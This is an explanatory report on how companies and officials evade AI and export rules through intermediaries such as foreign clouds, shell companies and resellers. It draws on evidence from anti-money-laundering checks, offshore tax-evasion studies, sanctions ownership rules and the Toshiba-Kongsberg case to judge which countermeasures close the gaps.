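# How AI rules are evaded through less regulated partners, and what has closed the gaps

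## How a partner can put an activity beyond a rule

Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) bind only some people, places, goods and acts. The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that put AI systems on the EU market, and several American cities forbid their own police to use facial recognition. In each case, those bound by the rule can often use a partner outside it, such as a foreign data centre, a subsidiary, a reseller or a neighbouring police force, to get a result that the rule stops them from getting directly. This is *circumvention*, which can be lawful or criminal, and the partner is the *intermediary*.

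The practice is much older than AI. Legal scholars study a broader form of it as regulatory arbitrage, which a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) defines as arranging an activity to exploit gaps or differences between laws. Tax shelters and shadow banking are standard examples. The post cites Victor Fleischer, who lists transaction costs and legal, professional, ethical and political constraints that limit such arrangements. So a rule with a gap may still stop people who lack good lawyers or a trusted partner abroad.

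### Chips, clouds and weights

AI chips are processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. Training a leading model takes many thousands of them, wired together in a data centre, a building that supplies power, cooling and network connections. *Compute* is the usual word for the computing power and infrastructure used to train and run a model.

Many developers rent their compute from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, which owns the machines. The customer sends data and instructions over the network and gets results back, possibly from another continent. This is called *remote access*, and it lets the customer use a chip without possessing it.

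Training adjusts billions of numbers, the model's *weights*, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has it can copy it, send it abroad or run the model on other machines. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further to change what it does. It usually takes a small fraction of the original compute, so a company that has obtained someone else's weights can adapt the model with far fewer chips than the original developer needed to train it.

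Chips, model weights and compute reach foreign users in different ways, which matters for regulation. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips at the border, but weights can be downloaded from another country. Compute doesn't have to cross a border, because customers can send their work to chips abroad.

### What a rule attaches to

A single body of law can apply to several things at once. *Export controls* are rules that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad or to certain users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs them for civilian and dual-use goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine an exporter's duties: the item, its destination, its recipient, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.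 Across AI law, a rule can apply to a place, a person or company, a good, an act or an effect, and evading each kind of rule takes a different sort of partner.

A partner can put an activity beyond a rule by hosting it in another country. If a country forbids training a certain kind of model on its soil, a developer there can rent a data centre across the border, train the model and download the weights. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI models in use, explains that a national regulator has direct legal authority over companies and users inside its territory but none outside it.

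A rule that names a company does not cover a partner with a different name. Suppose a government bars sales to Northlake Computing. Northlake's owner registers Southlake Computing, with the same engineers and warehouse, and Southlake places the order. In its guidance, BIS warns sellers to be suspicious of a new customer that shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List (the BIS list of named organisations to which exports need a licence), or that asks for a product the seller designed for a company now on that list.

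Controls on a good usually apply when it moves. Suppose exporting a certain chip to country B requires a licence. A cloud firm installs the chip in country C, where no licence is needed, and rents it by the hour to a laboratory in B. The laboratory gets its computation without the chip ever entering B. A US rule of November 2026 addresses chip rental of this kind.

People can evade a ban on an act by having a partner the ban does not cover perform it for them. Suppose a city forbids its police to run face-recognition searches. A detective emails a photograph to the county sheriff, whom the ban does not cover, and gets a name back. She has broken the ban if it also prohibits requesting or using the results, but not if it prohibits only operating the software.

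Rules based on where an AI system has its effects are harder to escape by moving the work, because the harm still occurs in the same place. The EU AI Act partly takes this approach. It covers companies outside the EU when their systems' output is used inside it, and its preamble cites preventing circumvention as a reason. But a partner can turn the output into a human decision before it has any effect in the EU. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes an arrangement in which the models run outside the EU and a person there reads their output and makes the decision. For instance, an overseas lender's staff could review AI credit scores for applicants in Lisbon and send them only a yes or no. The lender can then argue that nobody used an AI output in the EU. Yew and colleagues present this position as arguable, and a court might well reject it.

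Each of these ways of attaching a rule has a weak point, so legislators combine them. Under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), an item on no control list can still need a licence if its user or use is forbidden.

### Lawful gaps, deception and knowing breach

Tax law has the most developed vocabulary for distinguishing lawful from unlawful circumvention. The British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), describes avoidance in *Tax gaps* (2025) as operating "within the letter, but not the spirit, of the law". HMRC says in *No Safe Havens 2019* (2019) that evasion is always illegal and involves people or businesses deliberately failing to declare what they owe.

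Yew and colleagues carry the first idea over to AI with the older term *avoision*. They count conduct as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent and makes economic sense. The EU AI Act supplies the economics. They cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while fines run up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. A firm facing both numbers has reason to escape the duties and also reason to stay technically legal while doing it. (Some gaps are also deliberate. A legislature that exempts scientific research wants researchers to use the exemption.)

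In the second case, breach by deception, the partner may be innocent. Southlake falsely tells a careful chip seller that it will use the chips for weather forecasting in a permitted country, then ships them to a forbidden one. Delivering controlled goods to an unauthorised user or country is called *diversion*. BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* prohibits false or misleading statements to officials, including statements that reach them through another person. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1226* (2024), which sets minimum rules for criminal penalties in sanctions cases, requires member states to criminalise concealing the ultimate owner of frozen assets. Its preamble extends the offence of banned trade to goods that a trader routes through a third country. EU sanctions law calls such crimes "circumvention", a narrower use of the term than the one here.

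In the third case, the partner selling the chips knows where they are going and ships them anyway. US export law prohibits anyone, not just the seller, from financing, transporting, storing or servicing an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Wilful violators face fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar them from exporting. Deliberately ignoring the signs offers little protection, because the definition of knowledge that BIS quoted in a 2004 notice includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities may infer that awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts".

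The three cases are less clear in practice than in theory. The Tax Justice Network's *Tax avoidance and tax evasion*, a campaign group's explainer, says the legality of many complex cross-border structures is unknown until someone challenges them in court. US export law also prohibits any transaction made "with intent to evade" the regulations, so a chain of individually permitted steps may be unlawful because of its purpose, if prosecutors can prove that purpose.

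### Countermeasures and what each needs

A *know-your-customer (KYC) rule* requires a supplier to establish who its customers are and to refuse or report some of them. Banks have worked under such rules for decades. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version for cloud providers, who would verify customers above a set amount of compute, log what those customers use, report suspicious activity and refuse unverified customers. Regulators would inspect the records. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) say the US government would need to set a compute threshold that catches the most advanced developers without burdening everyone else, and update it over time. It would also need clear instructions on records and reports, enough expert staff to run the scheme, and foreign governments willing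 to adopt something similar. If foreign governments don't adopt similar rules, customers can move to a provider that doesn't check who they are.

KYC rules also differ in how thoroughly the supplier must check its customers. Under BIS's general guidance for exporters, a seller may rely on what the customer says unless there is a "red flag", such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. The seller may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales force to discourage customers from mentioning the end use. This is much weaker than a duty to verify every buyer, and a well-prepared front company raises no flags. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls the extension to AI natural given the success of KYC in finance, but that success should be checked against the banking record.

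An *ownership test*, one of two tests meant to cover a renamed company, applies a rule to any company that restricted parties own above a set share, usually 50 percent. It depends on finding the *beneficial owner*, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, whoever is named in its records. If two listed firms own 30 and 25 percent of Southlake, a 50 percent test covers it only if the test adds their stakes together. In September 2025, BIS told exporters that if they know a company has a listed owner, they must work out the percentage owned, but it suspended that instruction in November.

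A *headquarters test* applies a rule to a company based on where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered, regardless of its local address. The test needs no percentage threshold, and it covers a foreign subsidiary even if its parent isn't on a list. However, it misses partners with no corporate tie to a restricted company. An independent cloud firm passes both tests even if it works entirely for a restricted customer, so catching it requires a test of the customer too.

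A state can regulate a partner abroad through *extraterritorial reach*, which means applying its law to conduct or persons outside its territory. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains that international law often allows this but requires a genuine connection between the state and what it regulates. For example, the conduct may have substantial effects at home or threaten the state's security, or the actor may be a national. American law is stricter in one respect, because courts presume that a federal statute does not apply abroad unless Congress has clearly indicated that it does. Enforcement is the larger difficulty, since authority to make law for people abroad is separate from authority to compel them. The United States can prohibit a foreign cloud firm from renting out chips, but it can't send police into the data centre. It needs leverage, such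 as the firm's American assets or its need for more American chips.

Making the intermediary liable gives it a reason not to help evade a rule. This works only if a court can reach the intermediary, prosecutors can prove what it knew, and the penalty outweighs the profit. Proving knowledge is probably the hardest of these, which is one reason to pair liability with know-your-customer (KYC) duties. A supplier that had to question its customers and keep their answers has a harder time claiming ignorance.

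Governments can also keep controlling a good after it has been exported. US rules require licences for some re-exports from one foreign country to another. The *foreign direct product rule* also covers goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. This works only while foreign manufacturers need that technology, and only if someone can find out where the goods went. On its own, it doesn't prevent people from using a chip remotely, because the chip stays where its licence allows.

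The last remedy is for governments to agree on the same rule, so that no country is more lenient than the others. Broad agreement on AI looks distant. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the Asia-Pacific countries in its sample are not converging on a shared model. It also finds that South Korea's framework law differs as much from the voluntary tools of Japan and Singapore as either approach does from the European Union's. An agreement about one scarce good is more plausible, because it may need only the few governments whose companies make that good.

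### Telling whether a gap closed

Evaluating a countermeasure means finding out whether the forbidden activity fell, moved elsewhere, or became harder to see. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that companies respond to regulation by moving functions across organisational or national borders, or by replacing them with less visible substitutes, so that a rule appears to succeed while the harm returns in another form.

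Domestic records can greatly overstate a ban's effect. In a hypothetical example, laboratories in one country do 100 units of a certain kind of training a month. The government bans it, and inspectors then find only 10 units. If 70 units have moved to data centres abroad, the ban has cut the total by 20 percent, though the domestic record shows a fall of 90 percent. Even the 20 percent fall might have happened without the ban, for instance because chips became scarce. Whether a move means the rule has failed depends on the rule's aim. A city that stops its own police from running face searches, while the sheriff runs more of them, has succeeded if that was its only aim, but not if it wanted fewer searches of its residents.

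The number of detected cases doesn't show how common evasion is, because it also depends on how hard the authorities look. Tax authorities have worked on this problem longer than most. HMRC's *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020) separates what auditors miss in cases they never open from what they miss in cases they do open. Random audits help estimate the first, because statisticians can scale the results up to all taxpayers. Audits of suspicious cases are unrepresentative, so their results need statistical correction before they can be scaled up.

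For the second, HMRC multiplies what the auditors found. For business income on self-assessed returns, its central multiplier was 1.908, within a range from 1.000 to 3.075. If random audits imply £100 million of undeclared tax, the central estimate is £190.8 million, and the true figure might be anywhere from £100 million to £307.5 million. HMRC took those multipliers from American research on data from the late 1970s and early 1980s. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) put the whole shortfall for 2024 to 2025 at £59.2 billion, or 6.4 percent of the tax due, and rated about half of it as highly or very highly uncertain.

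A tax agency can draw a representative sample because it has a register of taxpayers and a programme of random checks. Chip smugglers file no returns, so investigators of export offences have to work largely from tips and suspicion. The cases they find are unrepresentative, and a rise in prosecutions could mean more smuggling or just more investigators.

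## Banks, shell companies and tax havens: the record of customer checks before AI

Finance offers better evidence on evasion than chip enforcement does. Researchers have posed as suspicious customers and counted how many firms turned them away, and economists have tracked bank deposits between countries as new tax rules took effect. Their results test the claim that know-your-customer (KYC) rules worked in finance and will therefore work for cloud firms.

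### From the account holder to the owner

The simplest customer check confirms that the person opening an account is who they claim to be. Governments later added harder duties, mostly through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to set standards against money laundering (disguising criminal proceeds as honest income). *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) picks out three standards that matter most here. Banks must identify their account holders, including the owners of any company that holds an account. Casinos, estate agents, lawyers and firms that set up companies have the same duty. Governments must also be able to find the beneficial owner of every company in good time.

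Banks also handle money for people they never meet. A small bank in Riga might keep a dollar account at a large bank in New York and send its clients' payments through it. In this arrangement, called *correspondent banking*, the New York bank relies on the Riga bank to check those clients carefully. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 bars American banks from holding such accounts for foreign banks that have no physical presence anywhere, and requires them to investigate the other foreign banks they serve.

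On paper, these rules spread almost everywhere. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) scored the laws of 61 jurisdictions on financial secrecy and money laundering from 1990 to 2015. Even the worst scorers in 2015 had stricter laws than most of the best scorers had in 1990.

A *shell company* is the standard way to get past a check that covers only the customer's name. It has no staff or product, but it is a legal entity and can open a bank account, own a ship or sign a lease. Most shell companies serve lawful purposes, such as holding shares. But suppose a smuggler pays a formation agent $500 for Harbour Trading Ltd, and the agent supplies a stand-in director, or nominee. A bank that checks only the name will find that the company's certificate, registration number and director are all genuine. If the police later ask who is behind the account,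 the bank can name only the company, the registry can name only the nominee, and the agent may never have recorded the smuggler's name. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, quotes one agent who told them that "no information is taken, so none can be given". The book also describes a plane carrying North Korean arms to Iran, which officials searched in Bangkok in December 2009. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, and nobody had any information on who controlled the company.

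Police powers mostly end at the border, and most company registries file what they receive without checking it. Findley and colleagues therefore argue that only formation agents can realistically establish who owns a company. They tested whether the agents do so.

### Posing as the customer

In 2010 and 2011 the researchers and their assistants sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 formation agents in 182 countries, including 1,785 in the United States. No register of these firms exists, so the team found them through web searches. The emails came from 21 invented consultants who wanted a company in order to pay less tax, limit their liability and keep their business confidential. In each email, the consultant asked what the company would cost and what identity documents the agent needed.

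The team assigned the messages at random, so any systematic difference in the replies comes from the message. In the baseline version, the consultant lived in one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In another, he advised on government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan. In a third, he worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia and held the passport of a country that agents might associate with terrorism. Other versions mentioned the FATF identification rule, warned of penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

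To comply, an agent had to ask for a certified copy of a government photo identity document. In 48 percent of replies, the agent failed to ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent the agent asked for none. Findley and colleagues also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of agents a customer must approach before one offers a company without asking for identification. The count is one divided by the share of emails that lead to such an offer. That share was 8.4 percent in their international sample, which gives a count of 12.

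The count was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in other developing countries and 7.8 in developed ones. Agents in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never offered an untraceable company. Most American agents ignored the emails, but 41.5 percent of those who answered asked for no identity documents, compared with 16.5 percent in the international sample.

Tax havens still do best under a stricter test, but the ranking of rich and poor countries changes. Allred and colleagues, using data on 1,639 firms in 176 countries, counted every reply that fell short of the full standard. The share was 35.5 percent in tax havens, 51.2 percent in the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and 55.6 percent in developing countries. They had expected the havens to do well because these small jurisdictions depend on selling companies and have little power to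 resist if FATF blacklists them. The United States, by contrast, has helped write FATF's rules and has little to fear from it.

The agents showed surprisingly little concern about who was asking. The table shows the share of all emails that produced an offer with no identification required, in the international sample and a separate American one.

| Message | International | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
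| Baseline | 8.7% | 11.1% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 10.1% |
| Terrorist-financing risk | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| Mentions the FATF rule | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| Warns of penalties (from FATF abroad, from the tax agency in the US) | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Offers extra money | 6.0% | not sent |

Only the terrorism profile and the American tax warning lowered the share by more than chance would explain. The procurement consultant got an untraceable company about as easily as the Norwegian did. Agents in the international sample were less likely to demand certified identification from the consultant than from the Norwegian, and an offer of extra money cut such demands from 18.9 to 14.2 percent of emails.

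About half the international emails and three quarters of the American ones went unanswered. Most of the silent agents were not turning away a suspicious customer, because when the team wrote to them again under another name, asking only whether they were still in business, more than 90 percent ignored that message too. Agents who asked for nothing by email probably would not have asked for a passport before closing the sale either. In an earlier study, Sharman had followed 45 firms to the final step, and none changed its requirements.

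Allred and colleagues found that a country's FATF grades on customer checks did not predict its agents' behaviour, and that its grade on beneficial ownership explained less than 4 percent of the variation. Governments therefore cannot rely on FATF's inspections to identify the countries with careful agents.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new ownership laws. The share of emails that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, and full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Refusals, which suggest more caution, also rose, from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. The pool of agents had changed between the rounds, so the small decline may not reflect weaker checks, but the results show no overall improvement.

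Governments had spent part of that decade building registers of company owners, but Findley and colleagues suspect the registers did little because owners could enter whatever they liked. The British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain began to require identity checks in November 2025. The United States passed an ownership-reporting law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country, which were most of the firms the law was meant to cover.

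For *Banking bad*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies and used them to ask all the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. Some of the companies suggested corruption, terrorism or tax evasion, and others were innocuous. The banks barely distinguished between them, despite having compliance departments and reputations that might be expected to make them more careful than formation agents. They were just as indifferent to how much money a customer offered, so greed is a poor explanation. The researchers think routine may be a better one, with bank staff following the same script whoever writes in. These results are discouraging for any KYC scheme that relies on suppliers to judge which customers are risky.

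### Do the checks reduce crime?

A rule that fails to stop the sale of untraceable companies could still make laundering slower and more expensive. But Ronald Pol, who has argued that anti-money-laundering rules achieve almost nothing, estimated in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that they affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. According to a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, a hundred times the amount recovered.

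These figures are not enough to support the conclusion. Pol describes the data as "poorly validated", and his earlier *Uncomfortable truths* treats the share of criminal funds that authorities seize as only an interim proxy for effectiveness. Seizures also don't measure deterrence. If customer checks raise a gang's laundering costs from 5 to 15 percent of its takings, or persuade an official to refuse a bribe he could not hide, the effect does not appear in the amount seized. There is also disagreement about what the policy is for. Ferwerda (2018) reports that European policymakers, practitioners and prosecutors name a range of goals besides reducing money laundering.

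Pol's number is weak, but that doesn't show that the rules work. Levi, Reuter and Halliday, whom Pol cites, concluded in 2018 that FATF's evaluations bear little resemblance to evaluation as social scientists understand it, which measures how well a policy achieves its goals. According to Findley and colleagues, FATF's executive secretary, David Lewis, said in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate" and blamed a habit of ticking boxes.

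Later research suggests that careful banks may make little difference to the total because tighter checks may mainly send a bank's worst customers to its competitors. Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) studied the reports of suspicious activity that American banks file with the government. Banks that had more growth from shale gas in unrelated states filed fewer reports, which suggests that reporting depends partly on a bank's commercial position and not only on its customers' conduct. Gao and colleagues conclude that lax banks and criminal clients tend to end up doing business together.

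### Following the deposits

Tax evasion is easier to study than laundering, because banks report the deposits they hold for foreigners to the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. Researchers can see, for example, how much money French residents hold in Swiss banks each quarter, but not which residents own it.

The European Union's savings directive took effect in July 2005. Switzerland and most of the other participating offshore centres agreed to tax the interest their banks paid to EU residents, at 15 percent at first and 35 percent from 2011. They sent three quarters of the revenue to the depositor's home country without naming the depositor. Depositors who let the bank report their interest did not pay this tax, so it fell only on people who were hiding the money.

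If a German had €1 million in a Zurich account earning 3 percent, the bank withheld €4,500 of her €30,000 interest, and Germany received €3,375 of that. If she transferred the account to a Panamanian company she owned, the bank withheld nothing, because the directive applied only to accounts that people held in their own names.

*Tax evasion and Swiss bank deposits* (Johannesen, 2014) compares Swiss deposits belonging to EU residents with those of other foreigners, who were not subject to the tax. The EU residents' deposits fell by 30 to 40 percent relative to the others within two quarters of the tax taking effect. That figure alone could make the tax look successful.

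Johannesen then looked for the money and found that Swiss deposits in the names of Panamanian owners had roughly doubled. EU residents' deposits in Macao and Panama, which had stayed outside the directive, also jumped. The size of that jump depends on the statistical model, and the sums were much smaller than those that left Switzerland. If people had been bringing money home, EU residents' Swiss deposits should have fallen most for countries with low taxes on interest, where declaring the money would have cost least, but he found no such pattern. The European Commission cited these results 18 times in its 2012 evaluation of the directive, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Economist spots tax haven loophole in EU legislation*.

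Bank deposits are only a small part of offshore wealth, so *Tax Evasion and the “Swiss Cheese” Regulation* (Martínez-Toledano and Roussille, 2024) also counts the shares and bonds that Swiss banks hold for their clients. It estimates that 73 percent of Europeans' wealth in Switzerland was still undeclared and untaxed in 2013. Some investors had avoided the tax by using shell companies, and others by swapping bonds for shares, since the EU directive taxed interest but not dividends. Before the tax, both Swiss and foreign clients kept about half their portfolios in interest-bearing assets. Two years after it began, Swiss clients kept 42 percent in these assets and foreign clients 30 percent. The directive raised an average of $104 million a year for EU countries, about 0.002 percent of their tax revenue.

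Governments next tried to weaken bank secrecy itself. In April 2009 the G20 threatened to punish tax havens that did not sign at least 12 treaties for exchanging bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, almost a third of them with one another. The treaties provided for exchange *on request*, so French officials, for example, had to name a taxpayer and already have good grounds for suspicion. *The End of Bank Secrecy* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) notes that officials rarely have such grounds. The United States made 894 requests under all its treaties from 2006 to 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

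Johannesen and Zucman used deposits in 13 havens to compare pairs of countries that had signed a treaty with each other and pairs that had not. A treaty between France and Switzerland, for instance, would cut French deposits in Switzerland by about 11 percent. Their working assumption is that tax evaders own half of such deposits. If so, evaders withdrew about 22 percent of their money, and most of them did not respond to the treaties.

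Those who did react mainly went elsewhere. Each further treaty that a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2 percent in every haven that had no treaty with it, and had no such effect in havens that did. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard and lost 15 percent of its deposits between 2007 and 2011. Cyprus signed two and gained 60 percent. Total deposits in the havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. (A wealth manager for one of France's richest people explained the logic on tape: he suggested moving her undeclared Swiss money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France.)

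### Automatic reporting

The United States departed from exchange on request in 2010, when Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA). The law took effect in 2014 and requires foreign banks to report their American account holders to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, without waiting for a request. A bank that refuses loses 30 percent of certain payments it receives from the United States.

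Studies of FATCA have looked for Americans who send money to a company in a tax haven, which then buys American shares so that the purchase looks like foreign investment. *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) reviews this research and reports that De Simone and colleagues found a significant fall in such investment from tax havens after FATCA. They also found that more money went into property and art, which banks did not have to report, and that more people gave up American citizenship. So the law reduced the use of the channel it covered, but some of the people affected switched to other ways of avoiding it.

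The OECD's Common Reporting Standard (CRS), agreed in 2014, extended automatic reporting to many countries at once. Banks identify accounts that belong to foreign residents and report the balances and income to their own tax authority, which passes the information to the owner's home country every year. The first exchanges took place in 2017. The United States, the largest financial centre in the world, did not join.

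Casi and colleagues compared deposits in tax havens with deposits in other countries, before and after each country adopted the standard, from late 2014 to the third quarter of 2017. In the published version of their study (2020), they found that deposits in the havens fell by 11.5 percent. They also found that about $45 billion left the havens while deposits in the United States rose by about $55 billion. The United States was the one major economy that had not adopted the standard, and in the working paper its deposits began to rise as soon as the standard took effect. This suggests that money moved from the havens to the United States, but deposit totals can't prove that the same people moved the same money.

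Evidence from Denmark is much more favourable. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026) reviews ten years of research on the standard, including an estimate, made with the Danish tax administration, that automatic exchange closed about 70 percent of the country's offshore tax gap. The amount of wealth held offshore did not fall, but the tax authority could now see most of it.

Deposit figures are therefore an imperfect measure of tax compliance. If an evader confesses and leaves the money in Zurich, he has started obeying the law, but the figures don't change. Moving the money to Miami instead reduces Swiss deposits, which looks like progress, even though he pays no more tax. The Danish estimate measures compliance more directly, but it covers only one country, and Parrinello warns that results may differ elsewhere.

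Tax authorities still have trouble matching shell companies to their owners. Parrinello compares the wealth that havens report with independent estimates of what they hold and finds about 40 percent missing from the reports. Tax authorities that shared statistics could match between 82 and 96 percent of the accounts that people held in their own names. Among companies that merely hold money, Denmark and Britain could match only 60 percent to their true owners.

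The standard also exempts "active" companies from naming their owners. A company qualifies if less than half its income comes from sources such as interest and rent, and less than half its assets are held to produce such income. The account holder declares which kind of company it is, and the bank is supposed to check. In figures from 16 countries, companies and other legal entities held 48 percent of the reported wealth, and about half of that belonged to active entities.

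### The Treasury's 50 percent rule

Sanctions law deals with shell companies differently. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and companies with whom Americans may not deal and whose property they must freeze. The freeze also covers any company in which those on the list own 50 percent or more. Since August 2014, OFAC has counted their combined stakes toward that threshold.

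The rule also covers chains of ownership, but it applies to each link separately instead of to the product of the shares. If a listed man owns 50 percent of Alder, which owns 50 percent of Birch, then Birch is frozen, although his economic share of it is only 25 percent. If he owns 49 percent of each of two firms that together own all of Cedar, then Cedar is free to trade, although his economic share of it is 49 percent.

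Owners can also use the 50 percent threshold to free a company from sanctions. A listed man with 60 percent of a company can sell 11 percent to a business friend and keep 49. The company is then no longer frozen automatically, even if he remains the largest shareholder and the board still does what he wants, because OFAC's test counts ownership and not control. OFAC warns Americans to be careful with companies that listed people control, and it can list such a company by name. It also tells them to check that a sale really took place. If the friend is only a nominee, the ownership has not changed, so the company is still frozen and doing business with it is a violation.

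Listing a company by name gives the government more bargaining power. OFAC had listed the Russian energy and metals group En+ along with its main owner, Oleg Deripaska. It removed the company in January 2019 after he agreed to cut his stake from about 70 percent to below 45. OFAC also obtained limits on his voting power, changes to the board and regular reports. A company frozen only because of its owner needs no such agreement if the owner sells enough of the stake abroad to fall below 50 percent, without American involvement. BIS adopted the same 50 percent test for listed owners in its September 2025 Affiliates Rule.

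### Coverage, automatic reports and penalties

A study summarised by the EU Tax Observatory estimates that automatic exchange of account information reduced deposits in tax havens by 25 percent on average, while exchange on request reduced them much less. With automatic exchange, a tax office receives a list of every reportable account, which it can compare with tax returns to find people it had no reason to suspect.

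Wide coverage matters because evaders need only one place to go. Johannesen and Zucman counted 52 havens and about 220 countries and territories, which makes around 11,000 possible treaties. From 2004 to mid-2011 the havens signed or amended 861. A haven could satisfy the G20 with 12 treaties and still advertise secrecy to residents of other countries, so Johannesen and Zucman favoured a single agreement covering all countries. The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) came close, with 125 tax administrations taking part by 2025. The range of assets covered matters too. Parrinello reports that about 9 percent of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British property, which the CRS did not include. Governments plan to start exchanging information on property and crypto-assets in 2028, but as of January 2026 only 50 countries had committed to do so for property and 75 for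 crypto-assets.

Someone also has to make intermediaries report truthfully. Research that Parrinello cites found that the standard increased the return of money from havens by up to 73 percent where enforcement was strong, and had no measurable effect where it was weak. Leaked records from a large bank in the Isle of Man suggest what weak enforcement can look like. The bank did not itself have to report 81 percent of the wealth it held for residents of participating countries, because the rules let it leave the reporting to funds, trust companies and other small firms. Clients controlled some of those firms, so they were in effect reporting on themselves.

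Large international banks are easier to put pressure on. In 2008 American authorities arrested a former employee of the Swiss bank UBS, and UBS eventually handed over information on thousands of clients and paid $780 million. FATCA made that kind of pressure routine by threatening to withhold part of banks' payments from the United States, which few banks can do without. *Rethinking the United States's Approach to Fighting Tax Evasion* proposes a similar penalty to bring more countries and banks into the international effort.

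The shell-company experiment supports the same conclusion. A warning about FATF penalties had no reliable effect on agents abroad, but American agents were less willing to sell an untraceable company when the email said that the IRS enforced the ownership rules. Sharman (2014) notes that this claim was false, but the agents evidently took it seriously, probably because the IRS, unlike FATF, can audit them.

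## Export controls that follow goods abroad: Toshiba, Huawei and Russia, 1987 to 2024

American export law did not cover the most notorious breach of Western export controls in the Cold War, because the machines sold were Japanese and the computers that ran them were Norwegian. Since then, the United States has extended its law to many goods that foreigners make abroad, and has threatened to cut off foreign banks that handle banned trade from the US financial system. Both methods have hurt their targets but left ways to evade the controls.

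### Propeller machines for Leningrad

From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through the Paris-based Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes it as a gentlemen's agreement. It was not based on a treaty, made decisions only by unanimous agreement and had about a dozen permanent staff. It could not punish a member that ignored the rules, and each government handled its own licensing and enforcement.

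Around 1980 the Soviet Union learned from an American spy ring that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. To make quieter propellers, it needed better machine tools. A Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba. Toshiba Machine sold a milling machine that moved along nine separately controlled axes, which let it cut very complicated shapes. Kongsberg Trade, part of a Norwegian state-owned arms company, agreed to supply the computers that guided it.

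The parties signed five contracts in 1981. C. Itoh, a large trading house, handled the sale of four machines. Toshiba Machine later admitted that it used C. Itoh, its regular export broker, to avoid making licensing officials suspicious. Wako Koeki took a finder's fee from both manufacturers. To get their export licences, the manufacturers declared that the machines had two axes and were going to a civilian plant in Leningrad. In Japan, no inspector questioned the application or noticed that the machine shipped was not the one on the permit. Some of the equipment went to a naval shipyard.

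The sellers named the Soviet Union as the destination instead of routing the goods through a third country, as most smugglers do, but they lied about the machine and its user. An inspector who compared the crate with the paperwork might have stopped the sale. Western intelligence apparently noticed nothing until 1985. Japanese officials attributed the discovery to a letter that Wako Koeki's Moscow manager sent to CoCom, while Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues. The public learned about the sale from a Detroit newspaper in April 1987.

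One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years and would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion in new anti-submarine defences. These figures deserve some caution because they circulated while Congress was deciding how to punish the companies, Japan disputed the American view of the damage, and the Soviet navy had also made its own advances.

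### What the allies and Congress changed

Japan had a legal problem as well as a shortage of inspectors. In 1969 a Tokyo court had ruled that the trade ministry could restrict exports only for economic reasons, which made its CoCom controls unlawful. The ministry kept applying them anyway, and exporters rarely objected. According to the Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that reviewed the system about three years after the scandal, officials had relied on companies to fill in their applications truthfully.

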